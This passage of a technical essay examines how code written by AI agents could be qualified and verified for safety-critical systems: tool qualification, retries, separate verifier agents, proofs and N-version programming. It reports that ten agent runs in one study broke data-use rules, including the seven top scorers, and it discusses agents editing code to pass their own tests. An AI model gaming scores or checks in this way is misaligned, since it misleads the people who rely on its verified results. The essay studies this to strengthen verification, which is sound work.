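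The evidence also has to stay valid. DO-330 lets a team reuse an earlier qualification if the tool, its version, its requirements and its operating environment are unchanged. If only the environment has changed, the user has to analyze the effect and show that the earlier tests still represent the new environment. If the tool itself has changed, the team has to analyze the impact and may have to repeat some verification. Zietsman stresses that the applicant has to demonstrate that a qualification still holds. A team cannot do this for a hosted agent unless the provider commits by contract to keep the model and harness unchanged.

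### An agent that does the checking

An agent can also review code or write tests for it, where the danger is that it misses a defect. These uses fall under criterion 2 or 3, so for much of this work a team needs only TQL-5, which requires nothing from the model's developer. This makes checking the easiest role in which to qualify an agent, at least on paper.

The team first has to write testable requirements for the tool. LDRA, which sells testing tools, says in its briefing *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* that these must be verifiable and detailed enough to show that the tool does the work it replaces. "Report every division whose divisor could be zero" meets that description, but people who use agents as reviewers tend to ask for something closer to "Find the bugs," which does not.

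An agent may detect a defect on one run and miss it on the next, so it can do perfectly on a qualification test and still miss defects in use. Suppose it detects a certain kind of defect 80% of the time. If a qualification test shows it ten examples of the defect, once each, it has about an 11% chance of finding all ten. In use, a single review would miss the defect 20% of the time. A team that reran the review until it reported no defects would have about a 49% chance of accepting the defective file within three tries, assuming independent runs. Repeated reviews help only if the team follows up every reported problem, even if later runs don't report it.

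Standards treat checking tools more lightly because two separate processes have to fail before an error gets through: one introduces the error and the other misses it. This reasoning is weak if the same model writes and reviews the code, because two agents that share a model may misread a requirement in the same way, even in separate sessions. For tools that combine the two jobs, the FAA's 2003 order required the team to qualify the whole tool as strictly as the airborne software unless it could show that neither function affected the other's output.

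A tool's classification also depends on whether it can change the code. The FAA order describes a testing tool that adds measuring instructions to the code and removes them afterward. If nobody checks the result, the order does not class the tool as a verification tool, because it could have altered the program. By the same reasoning, an agent that reviews code and can also edit it belongs with the tools that write code.

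An alternative is to have the agent write the code and a conventional, qualified tool check it. Pothon lists what a team has to consider when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one. The checks have to cover all the objectives that apply to the output, and the team has to set up the checker correctly. No single error, for example in a shared library, should be able to affect both tools, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker. An agent that can change the checker's settings or suppress its warnings would fail the last condition.

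It is less certain how much certification credit a team can earn by checking one unqualified tool with another. Pothon notes in *Dissimilar tools* that DO-330 mentions separately developed tools as an alternative way to qualify a tool but does not specify how much credit they earn, so certification authorities may decide differently. A team using two different models to check each other would face the same uncertainty.

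A team might also ask an agent to write the checking tool, in which case DO-330 applies its rule again to the agent. FAS explains that a team developing a tool for TQL-1 to TQL-4 also has to qualify any tool it uses in development whose output it doesn't check. If the agent could insert an error into the checker, the agent needs the same qualification level as the checker.

### Whether a person has to stay in the loop

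Some engineers think an agent's output does not fit qualification at all. Charrier (2026), of the software company Wind River, argues this in *AI-Based Tooling*, a set of slides for a June workshop of ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. Charrier describes AI results as probabilistic approximations that do not suit a process built on predictability. Charrier also asks how the model was trained, whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. The slides conclude that people have to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

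Seres reached a similar conclusion for the space sector, calling qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". A team should therefore mark everything a model has generated and record whether a person has reviewed it, so that people can later tell which requirements, code or tests still need review. Seres works for a company that sells AI software for this kind of process assurance, and in the same slides expects models to automate many of the tasks around it.

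Thomas and Wagner (2026) take a less categorical view in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the automotive engineering society SAE. They sort uses of language models by how independently the model works, how much its output matters and how easily people can inspect that output. They think the tools offer substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without safeguards. They warn against both relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason.

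The opposing argument is that human programmers vary too. Two engineers given the same requirement write different code, and no standard requires a team to qualify its programmers. The aerospace trade association AIA describes tool qualification as assurance that a tool performs a process as well as a human would, which suggests that the benchmark is human performance rather than perfect repeatability.

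This argument is sound for an agent that drafts code, but it doesn't justify fewer checks. Human programmers can work without being qualified because the team verifies their code, applying the same checks to experienced programmers and beginners. An agent's code must undergo the same verification if the agent is to have the same freedom. Under DO-178C, much of the confidence in software also comes from a disciplined process, not just from the finished product. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety calls on the industry to treat AI "as a tool, not a human", and to assign responsibility clearly.

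Charrier's objection to randomness seems less decisive, because teams can make an agent repeatable and the FAA has accepted some harmless variation. The lack of a complete specification, limited access to the model's internals and frequent changes to hosted models are harder to overcome. None of these problems prevents an agent from drafting code for people to verify.

The remaining question is how well people can verify the code. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 200 lines an hour and an agent writes 4,000 lines a day. Reviewing one day's output would take 20 hours, or two and a half people working a full day. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever agents write faster than people can read. Much of the code will also look right whether or not it is, because language models are good at producing plausible text, a problem Seres summarizes as "persuasive ≠ correct".

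*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research showing that people who oversee many automated decisions tend to trust the system too much, which is known as automation bias. If tired reviewers approve most changes after a quick look, the project's records will show full verification even though the code received much less. The team is then relying on an unqualified tool without having decided to. Under ISO 26262, the team may also have assigned the agent too low a tool confidence level, because it assumed that reviewers would find the agent's errors.

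Teams can limit the amount of code an agent submits in a day, or measure how many planted defects the reviewers find as the volume grows. Either would reduce the speed that made the agent attractive. The next section covers how well particular checks catch wrong code.

### Standards in preparation

Most new work on AI in safety standards concerns models that run inside the product, such as a neural network that recognizes runways or pedestrians. The table gives the main documents' positions, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* slides and Zietsman's paper, both from 2026.

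| Document | Status | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, from the aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE | In development, with publication planned for the end of 2026 | Machine learning inside aviation systems |
| NPA 2025-07, from the EU aviation regulator EASA | Proposal | Trustworthiness of AI in aviation products |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published | AI in road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC 22440 | Draft | AI in safety functions, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools |
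| Predetermined change control plans, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Guidance issued | Machine learning inside medical devices |

Of these standards, only the draft ISO/IEC 22440 has an appendix devoted to AI development tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* singles out the appendix but does not describe its contents. The draft covers functional safety in general, so even after it is published, aviation and car projects would still need their own authorities or standards to accept it.

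Zietsman explains why aviation has dealt first with models that are part of the product. DO-178C calls for engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but a neural network's behavior comes from training and can't be traced this way. ED-324 would replace some of this tracing with evidence about the data, the model and the conditions in which the model may operate. Code written by an agent is ordinary source code that people can read, test and trace, which may be why regulators have felt less need for new rules about it.

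The FDA's change control plans let a manufacturer define in advance how a model in a device may change and what performance it must maintain. They do not cover an agent that edits the device's conventional software. IEC 62304, the medical software standard, has no equivalent of DO-330's five tool qualification levels. US rules require device makers to validate the software they use in production or in their quality systems for its intended use, but leave them to decide how much evidence an agent needs.

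In aviation, a team could also propose its own approach. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) describes DO-178C and DO-330 as an acceptable way to comply with the rules, but not the only one. An alternative has to provide an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA has to approve it. A team wanting to qualify an agent on statistical evidence would have to persuade EASA that such evidence is equivalent.

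### Certifying against a stated failure rate

Levy and Perl propose certifying AI systems with statistical evidence. They argue that current laws, including the EU's AI Act, require high-risk systems to be safe without stating an acceptable failure rate. Under their scheme, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which that limit applies. The developer then samples the system's behavior in those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is within the limit, and it must be tested again after a material update.

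The calculation uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the model's internals. RoMA starts from one input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the model gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

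On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method needed hours. RoMA's assumption of a normal distribution often fails for language models when the altered inputs contain typing errors. In one such test, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost when the assumption fails.

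Their example is an automatic emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide this limit among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, weighted by how often each occurs. The work is a proof of concept, and they leave tests on a deployed system for later.

The limit is far beyond what the method could show in practice. gRoMA's margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $n$ independent samples is likely to be from the true value. For a margin $t$ and a permitted error probability $\alpha$, it requires

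$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

With $t$ at one in a billion and 99% confidence, $n$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. The zero-failure rule needs only 4.6 billion samples for the same limit, but it uses only failure counts, not the model's scores. Estimating such rare events with a normal curve is also risky, because a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. Agreement to within 1% on small networks cannot show that the curve is accurate that far from the average.

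The scheme certifies models inside products, and RoMA does not apply directly to a coding agent, which produces a patch and has no fixed list of answers to score. A publicly stated limit could still apply. For example, an authority might allow a team to drop a particular review if the agent introduces a dangerous fault in fewer than 1 in 1,000 changes. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 changes from one version of the agent with no dangerous faults. The team would also need a way to judge those changes that is more reliable than the review it wants to drop.

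## Accepting agent-written code: checks, retries and redundant versions

A team that fully verifies an agent's code doesn't have to qualify the agent as a tool, but every check the team uses can pass some wrong code. The amount of wrong code that ends up in the product depends on the check, how often the agent writes wrong code, and how many attempts the team allows.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an agent writes correct code for a task with probability $p$. A check accepts all correct code, and it accepts wrong code with probability $f$, the false acceptance rate. Correct code then makes up a share $p$ of all attempts, and wrong code that passes makes up $(1-p)f$, so the chance that accepted code is correct is

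$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If the checks accept all correct code and 5% of incorrect code, then 99.4% of the accepted code is correct on a task where the agent succeeds 90% of the time. On a task where it succeeds 10% of the time, only 69% of the accepted code is correct, even though the test report looks the same.

Some checks also reject correct code. If a check accepts correct code with probability $g$, then $pg$ replaces $p$ in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. False rejections therefore raise the share of wrong code among accepted code, as well as wasting time.

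### Retrying until something passes

A team can rarely tell in advance which tasks its agent will find hard. Suppose the team has 1,000 tasks, the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the rest, and $f$ is 5%. One attempt at each task gives 500 correct patches and 500 wrong ones, and 25 of the wrong ones pass. Wrong patches then make up 25 of the 525 accepted, or 4.8%.

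The obvious next step is to run the agent again on the 475 tasks without an accepted patch. The table shows the expected numbers if the team allows up to five attempts per task.

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Wrong share of patches accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500.0 | 25.0 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 475 | 85.5 | 19.5 | 18.6% |
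| 3 | 370 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 28.9% |
| 4 | 313 | 31.6 | 14.1 | 30.8% |
| 5 | 267 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 31.0% |
| All five | | 684.5 | 87.0 | 11.3% |

Retrying solves about 184 more tasks but also lets in 62 more wrong patches. The agent finishes nearly all the easy tasks on the first attempt, so 90% of the tasks left for the second are hard. From then on, most attempts are at tasks the agent gets right 10% of the time. If its success rate were 50% on all 1,000 tasks, retries would not raise the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which would be 4.8% on every attempt.

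The table assumes that each new wrong patch has a fresh 5% chance of passing. A test suite may instead have fixed gaps, so that it passes any patch on, say, 5% of the tasks and makes no mistakes on the rest. The first attempt would still let in 25 wrong patches, but every later patch that passed would be correct, and the wrong share would fall to 3.5% after five attempts. Real checks probably fall somewhere between the two cases. An agent that edits its code until the tests pass is likely to do worse than either.

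In both cases the attempt number is evidence about the patch, so the team should record it, along with the rejected attempts. It can then audit samples of patches accepted on the first attempt and on later attempts to see whether the later ones are worse. Patches that needed several attempts might get a full human review. The team should also record attempts within a run. Kirchner and Knoll's cruise-control code needed about 16 iterations to pass, which would not be visible in a record of only the final pass.

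A stricter check reduces the problem but does not remove it. If $f$ is 0.5% instead of 5%, wrong code makes up 0.5% of accepted code after one attempt and 1.3% after five.

### Keeping the best of several attempts

When a task is scored rather than passed or failed, a team can run the agent several times and keep the best result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much this helps. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They then scored each finished program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

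The three studies comprised 584 runs, all on this one task. In the main study, three agents each worked with two models, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times under fixed settings. The standard deviation across runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. A team that compared two agents on the same model, with three runs each, would have ranked the weaker one higher in 28% to 44% of cases. Because of this spread, telling the agents apart takes the 39 to 113 runs of each given earlier.

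Choosing a good program took only a few attempts. Keeping the best of three raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493, and keeping the best of ten raised it to 0.7548. Most of the benefit was protection against a bad run. With ten attempts instead of one, the 5th percentile of the scores rose by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. Three attempts cost roughly $2 at list prices.

The two jobs need such different numbers of runs because a finished program can be scored precisely. The agents had a file of 100,000 labeled flights to check their progress, and a program's score on it predicted its rank on the hidden flights almost perfectly. An agent's average quality is harder to estimate, because each run gives only one sample.

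The rules barred agents from training on that file of labeled flights and from computing statistics on the batch of flights to be predicted. Ten of the 312 runs in the main study broke one of these rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs. The best of them scored 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best run that followed the rules.

A team that drew ten runs at random from the 312 and kept the one with the top score would end up with one of those seven about 20% of the time, compared with about 2% for a single run. Each extra run adds another chance of getting a program that scores well by breaking the rules, so the team has to reject such programs before it compares scores. In a brake controller, for example, a function might meet its time limit by skipping a sensor check.

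None of the ten runs had access to the hidden flights. The runs that trained on the extra file may really have predicted better, since they had more data from the right year. But a rule can matter for reasons the score does not measure. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each program used its data and reading every suspicious case. They recommend making violations impossible where a team can, for example by keeping the labels behind an interface that returns only a score.

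When the programs were also tested on a million flights from the following year, the average gain over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and the benefit of keeping the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 did worse than the starting program. A team that uses one set of data to pick the best attempt should therefore confirm the choice with data from a later period.

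### Tests by a separate verifier

An agent often writes the tests for its own code. Sion and April explain in *Who Verifies the Builder* (2026) why such tests are weak evidence. The agent may adjust the code to fit the tests, or it may misread the specification and build the same mistake into both. Even when the code is correct, the tests cover only what the agent thought to test, so a later change can break some other behavior unnoticed.

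They propose that a second agent, the verifier, should work in a fresh session without the builder's conversation. The verifier first writes tests from the specification alone, and nobody may change these tests afterward. It then reads the code and adds more tests. To help it find gaps in its tests, it also gets copies of the program with small deliberate errors that the tests have missed. If a test fails, the builder learns which input caused the failure and what went wrong, but never sees the test itself.

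Sion and April tried this on three small Python services, for document storage and payments, room booking, and equipment loans. They used 46 seeded faults, each a small deliberate error that the basic tests given to the builder did not catch. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both the builder and the verifier, in separate sessions, and they repeated the experiment five times per service. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the seeded faults on average, and the verifier's caught 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults and worse on one, and the two tied on the other 34.

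The payment service shows where the difference came from. Each payment request carries a key so the server can recognize a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The specification ties the key to the user, and the builder implemented this correctly but never tested it. A seeded fault tied the key to the login session instead, so a user who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one elsewhere in the service, while the verifier caught them in 6 of 10 chances.

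If the seeded faults resembled an agent's real mistakes, $f$ would be about 15% for the builder's tests and 5% for the verifier's. In the retry example, an $f$ of 15% would mean that a quarter of the code accepted after five attempts was wrong. The true rate for the builder's tests is probably higher, because the builder edits its code until they pass. The experiment could not measure either rate on real mistakes, because every program the builder wrote was correct.

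The verifier also rejected correct code. Only about 1 in 140 of its tests checked for something the specification did not require, but one such test is enough to block a program. A bug in the software that ran the tests caused many more false alarms. After Sion and April corrected for it, the verifier's tests still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. Somebody therefore has to rule on disputed tests, because if the team drops every test the builder disputes, the builder is again judging its own work.

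GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests did. Sion and April tested only this one alternative model, so they cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 was a weaker tester or whether using a different model does not help. DO-178C asks for more independence between development and verification as the software level rises. An applicant would have to persuade the certification authority that a second session of the same model is independent enough.

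### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every input. In an interactive theorem prover such as Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or an agent writes a program, states a property it should have, and supplies a proof. A small trusted part of the prover checks each step. An invalid proof has almost no chance of passing, so $f$ is practically zero for the stated property.

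When $f$ is zero, the number of attempts does not matter. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a statement about a small program that their agent proved after trying 59 steps, 48 of which failed. The finished proof is as valid as one found without any failed steps.

Proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Tu and colleagues report that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 22 person-years. The proofs for the CompCert compiler took six person-years and were eight times as long as the compiler. Without help, Tu and colleagues' agent proved 30.9% of a set of statements taken from benchmark programs, but such figures go out of date quickly as models improve.

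Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 build a complete program this way. The program is an interpreter that executes 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design, in software. The agents wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, including the proofs, and a conversion tool turned the program part into 2,848 lines of C++. This took less than 30 minutes, and no person intervened after the start.

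Rocq guarantees only that the program has the properties somebody wrote down. For example, one RISC-V instruction jumps to an address calculated from a register, and the agents proved that the lowest bit of the new address is always zero. A program that always jumped to address zero would also have that property. The agents proved other properties that determine the address exactly, but a person still has to judge whether the properties together match the RISC-V manual, and nobody did so in this project. The code and the properties both came from a plan that an agent had written, so a misreading of the manual in the plan could have appeared in both, and Rocq would still have accepted the proof.

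Retries can cause trouble here too, because repeated failure can change what the agents are proving. If a proof keeps failing, Fang and Xiong's system compares the property with the original requirement and may rewrite the property, which is sensible when the property was wrong. A team could log every change to a property and have a person read the final list of properties, which is much shorter than the C++ code.

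The guarantee is also limited to the Rocq program. Fang and Xiong assume that the conversion to C++ is correct. Another 88 lines of C++, which handle input and output, have no proof. Integers in Rocq can be any size, but the C++ program stores them in 64 bits, so the proofs apply only if the values fit.

To cover these gaps, Fang and Xiong tested the finished interpreter. It passed all 265 tests, about six per instruction, and ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs without crashing or hanging. The second method, called fuzzing, detects only crashes and hangs, so an interpreter that added two numbers incorrectly would have passed. The 265 tests were also written by a language model, which could have misread the manual in the same way as the agents that wrote the code. Comparing the interpreter's results on random programs with those of an established RISC-V simulator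 would be a more independent check.

The 98.2 million inputs can't support a failure rate estimate either. The fuzzer chose them to reach unusual parts of the code, so they do not follow an operational profile.

Fang and Xiong report one run with Rocq and one with Dafny, a language whose tools search for proofs automatically. The Dafny run had not finished after 30 minutes. One run with each is too few to show how often agents would succeed, but this uncertainty does not weaken the proofs in the finished interpreter.

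### Why separate versions fail together

A team could also install several versions of a program and combine their answers, which engineers call N-version programming. They hope that programs written separately will fail on different inputs, so that when one fails, the others can still give the right answer. The method has been rare because each version costs about as much as the first, but an agent can write extra versions cheaply.

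Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, analyze such programs with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that a newly written version fails on demand $x$. If two people or two agent runs write their versions separately, both versions fail on $x$ with probability $q(x)^2$. Averaged over the operational profile, the chance that both fail on the next demand is

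$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \text{Var}(q)$$

The first term on the right is the estimate that assumes independent failures. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least that high. The two are equal only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose each version fails half the time on the same 2% of demands and never on the others. Each version then fails on 1% of demands on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. The true figure is 2% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high. Adding the second version therefore only halves the failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%. For the same reason, pass^2 is higher than the square of pass@1 when an agent finds some tasks harder than others.

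These figures are for a system that fails only when both versions fail, such as a reactor protection system in which either version can trigger the shutdown. If three versions vote instead, the system fails when at least two are wrong, which has probability $3q^2-2q^3$ on demand $x$. At $q = 0.5$ this is also 0.5, so the three versions together would fail on 1% of demands, as often as one version alone, whereas the estimate assuming independent failures is about 0.03%.

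Two runs of the same agent fit this model well because both programs come from the same distribution. Run-to-run variation helps here. If the agent wrote the same program every time, $q$ would be either 0 or 1 on each demand, and a second version would add nothing.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions from two different sources, A and B. The chance of a joint failure is then

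$$E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A]\,E[q_B] + \text{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

If the demands that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then does better than independence would predict. This is the theoretical argument for using different models or programming languages, or for pairing an agent with a person.

### Experiments with people and agents

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program written separately by human programmers fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two universities, 27 students each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared the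 answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed on two of those tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Some students had made the same mistake. For instance, when deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one had checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgotten 180.

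Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not hold for others, and said that it did not make N-version programming useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. After studying the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures. Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

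*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents. It combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

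That is 3.7 times the prediction, while the students' programs failed together about 10 times as often as predicted. The lower ratio does not show that the agents' mistakes were more varied, because one agent-written program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with its failures account for about 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures. Without that program, the ratio would probably be above 10.

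Most of the joint failures came from a geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or harness did not prevent this mistake.

Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful. They tested every possible group of three among the 48 programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed.

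This overstates the effect of voting. In 10,296 of the 11,844 groups without a failure, at least two of the three programs never failed alone, so the vote was correct whatever the third did. The program with 10,469 failures also raised the average for single programs, which would be about 173 without it. Voting did protect against that program, which would be useful to a team that couldn't tell which of its programs was bad. But voting could not correct a mistake that many programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

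Voting also did little for smaller programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt wording.

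### Pairing an agent's program with a person's

Almeida and colleagues compared programs written by language models with programs that people submitted to a contest website years earlier, before such models were common. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program. If the two programs failed independently, this factor would be one divided by the failure probability of a single program.

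| Contest problem | Failure probability of one program | Two by people | Two by models | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairs of model-written programs fell short of independence on every problem. They beat pairs of human-written programs by a wide margin on 3n+1 but did worse on Factovisors at this level of reliability. Human pairs also did better on a third problem, Factors and Factorials, at a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, with a factor of 2,093 against 1,206 for model pairs. Mixed pairs were usually best.

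On the 3n+1 problem, programs written by people failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, while programs from the commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time on the same tests. Each test gives the program the two ends of a range, and in exactly 3,725 tests the first number is larger than the second. Many people had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. The models may have avoided this mistake because contest sites and forums have discussed the problem for years. The models may not have that advantage on the specification of a new medical device.

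Some mixed pairs on 3n+1 did better than they would have if their programs failed independently. The most extreme pairing combined people's programs with those of smaller open models and failed 2.9 million times less often than a single program. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive, because the models' programs were poor and the human-written ones provided nearly all of the reliability.

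They also varied the temperature. On 3n+1 and Factovisors, pairs of model-written programs gained most from redundancy at 1.5, the highest setting. But the number of usable programs for Factovisors fell from 3,723 at 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. In pairs with a human-written program, temperature made no difference. More randomness makes an agent's errors more varied, which helps only if the team can accept discarding more bad programs.

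### What a second version can support

A team with two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands can claim that both fail together once in a million only if the failures are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how easily a long test could mislead a team into assuming independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the team might conclude that the versions fail independently. It would then claim one joint failure in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too optimistic.

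A team that tests the pair as one system does not need to assume that the two programs fail independently. The zero-failure rule then applies to the pair as it would to a single program.

A second version can also serve as a check. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their outputs stay too far apart. Swedish railway signals similarly turned red if their two programs disagreed. Such a system is dangerous only when both programs make matching errors, but it needs a safe state to fall back on, such as a stopped train. It therefore doesn't suit an aircraft's main flight controls, which cannot simply switch off.

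If a system has no safe state, the team can compare the versions before installation and install only one. When versions disagree, at least one is wrong or the specification is unclear. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an unclear rule for comparing angles. In Sion and April's study, the verifier working from the specification alone raised at least one question about it in 91% of runs.

Comparing versions misses the mistakes they share. In the example where versions fail half the time on 2% of demands, a second version is wrong on half of the demands where the first one fails. If wrong answers always match, as they must when the answer is yes or no, the comparison detects only half of the first version's failures. The $f$ for each failure is therefore 50%, although the comparison has many chances to detect a fault that affects many demands. The mistakes most likely to go undetected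 are those that nearly every version makes, such as the circle error, and running the same agent more times would not remove them.
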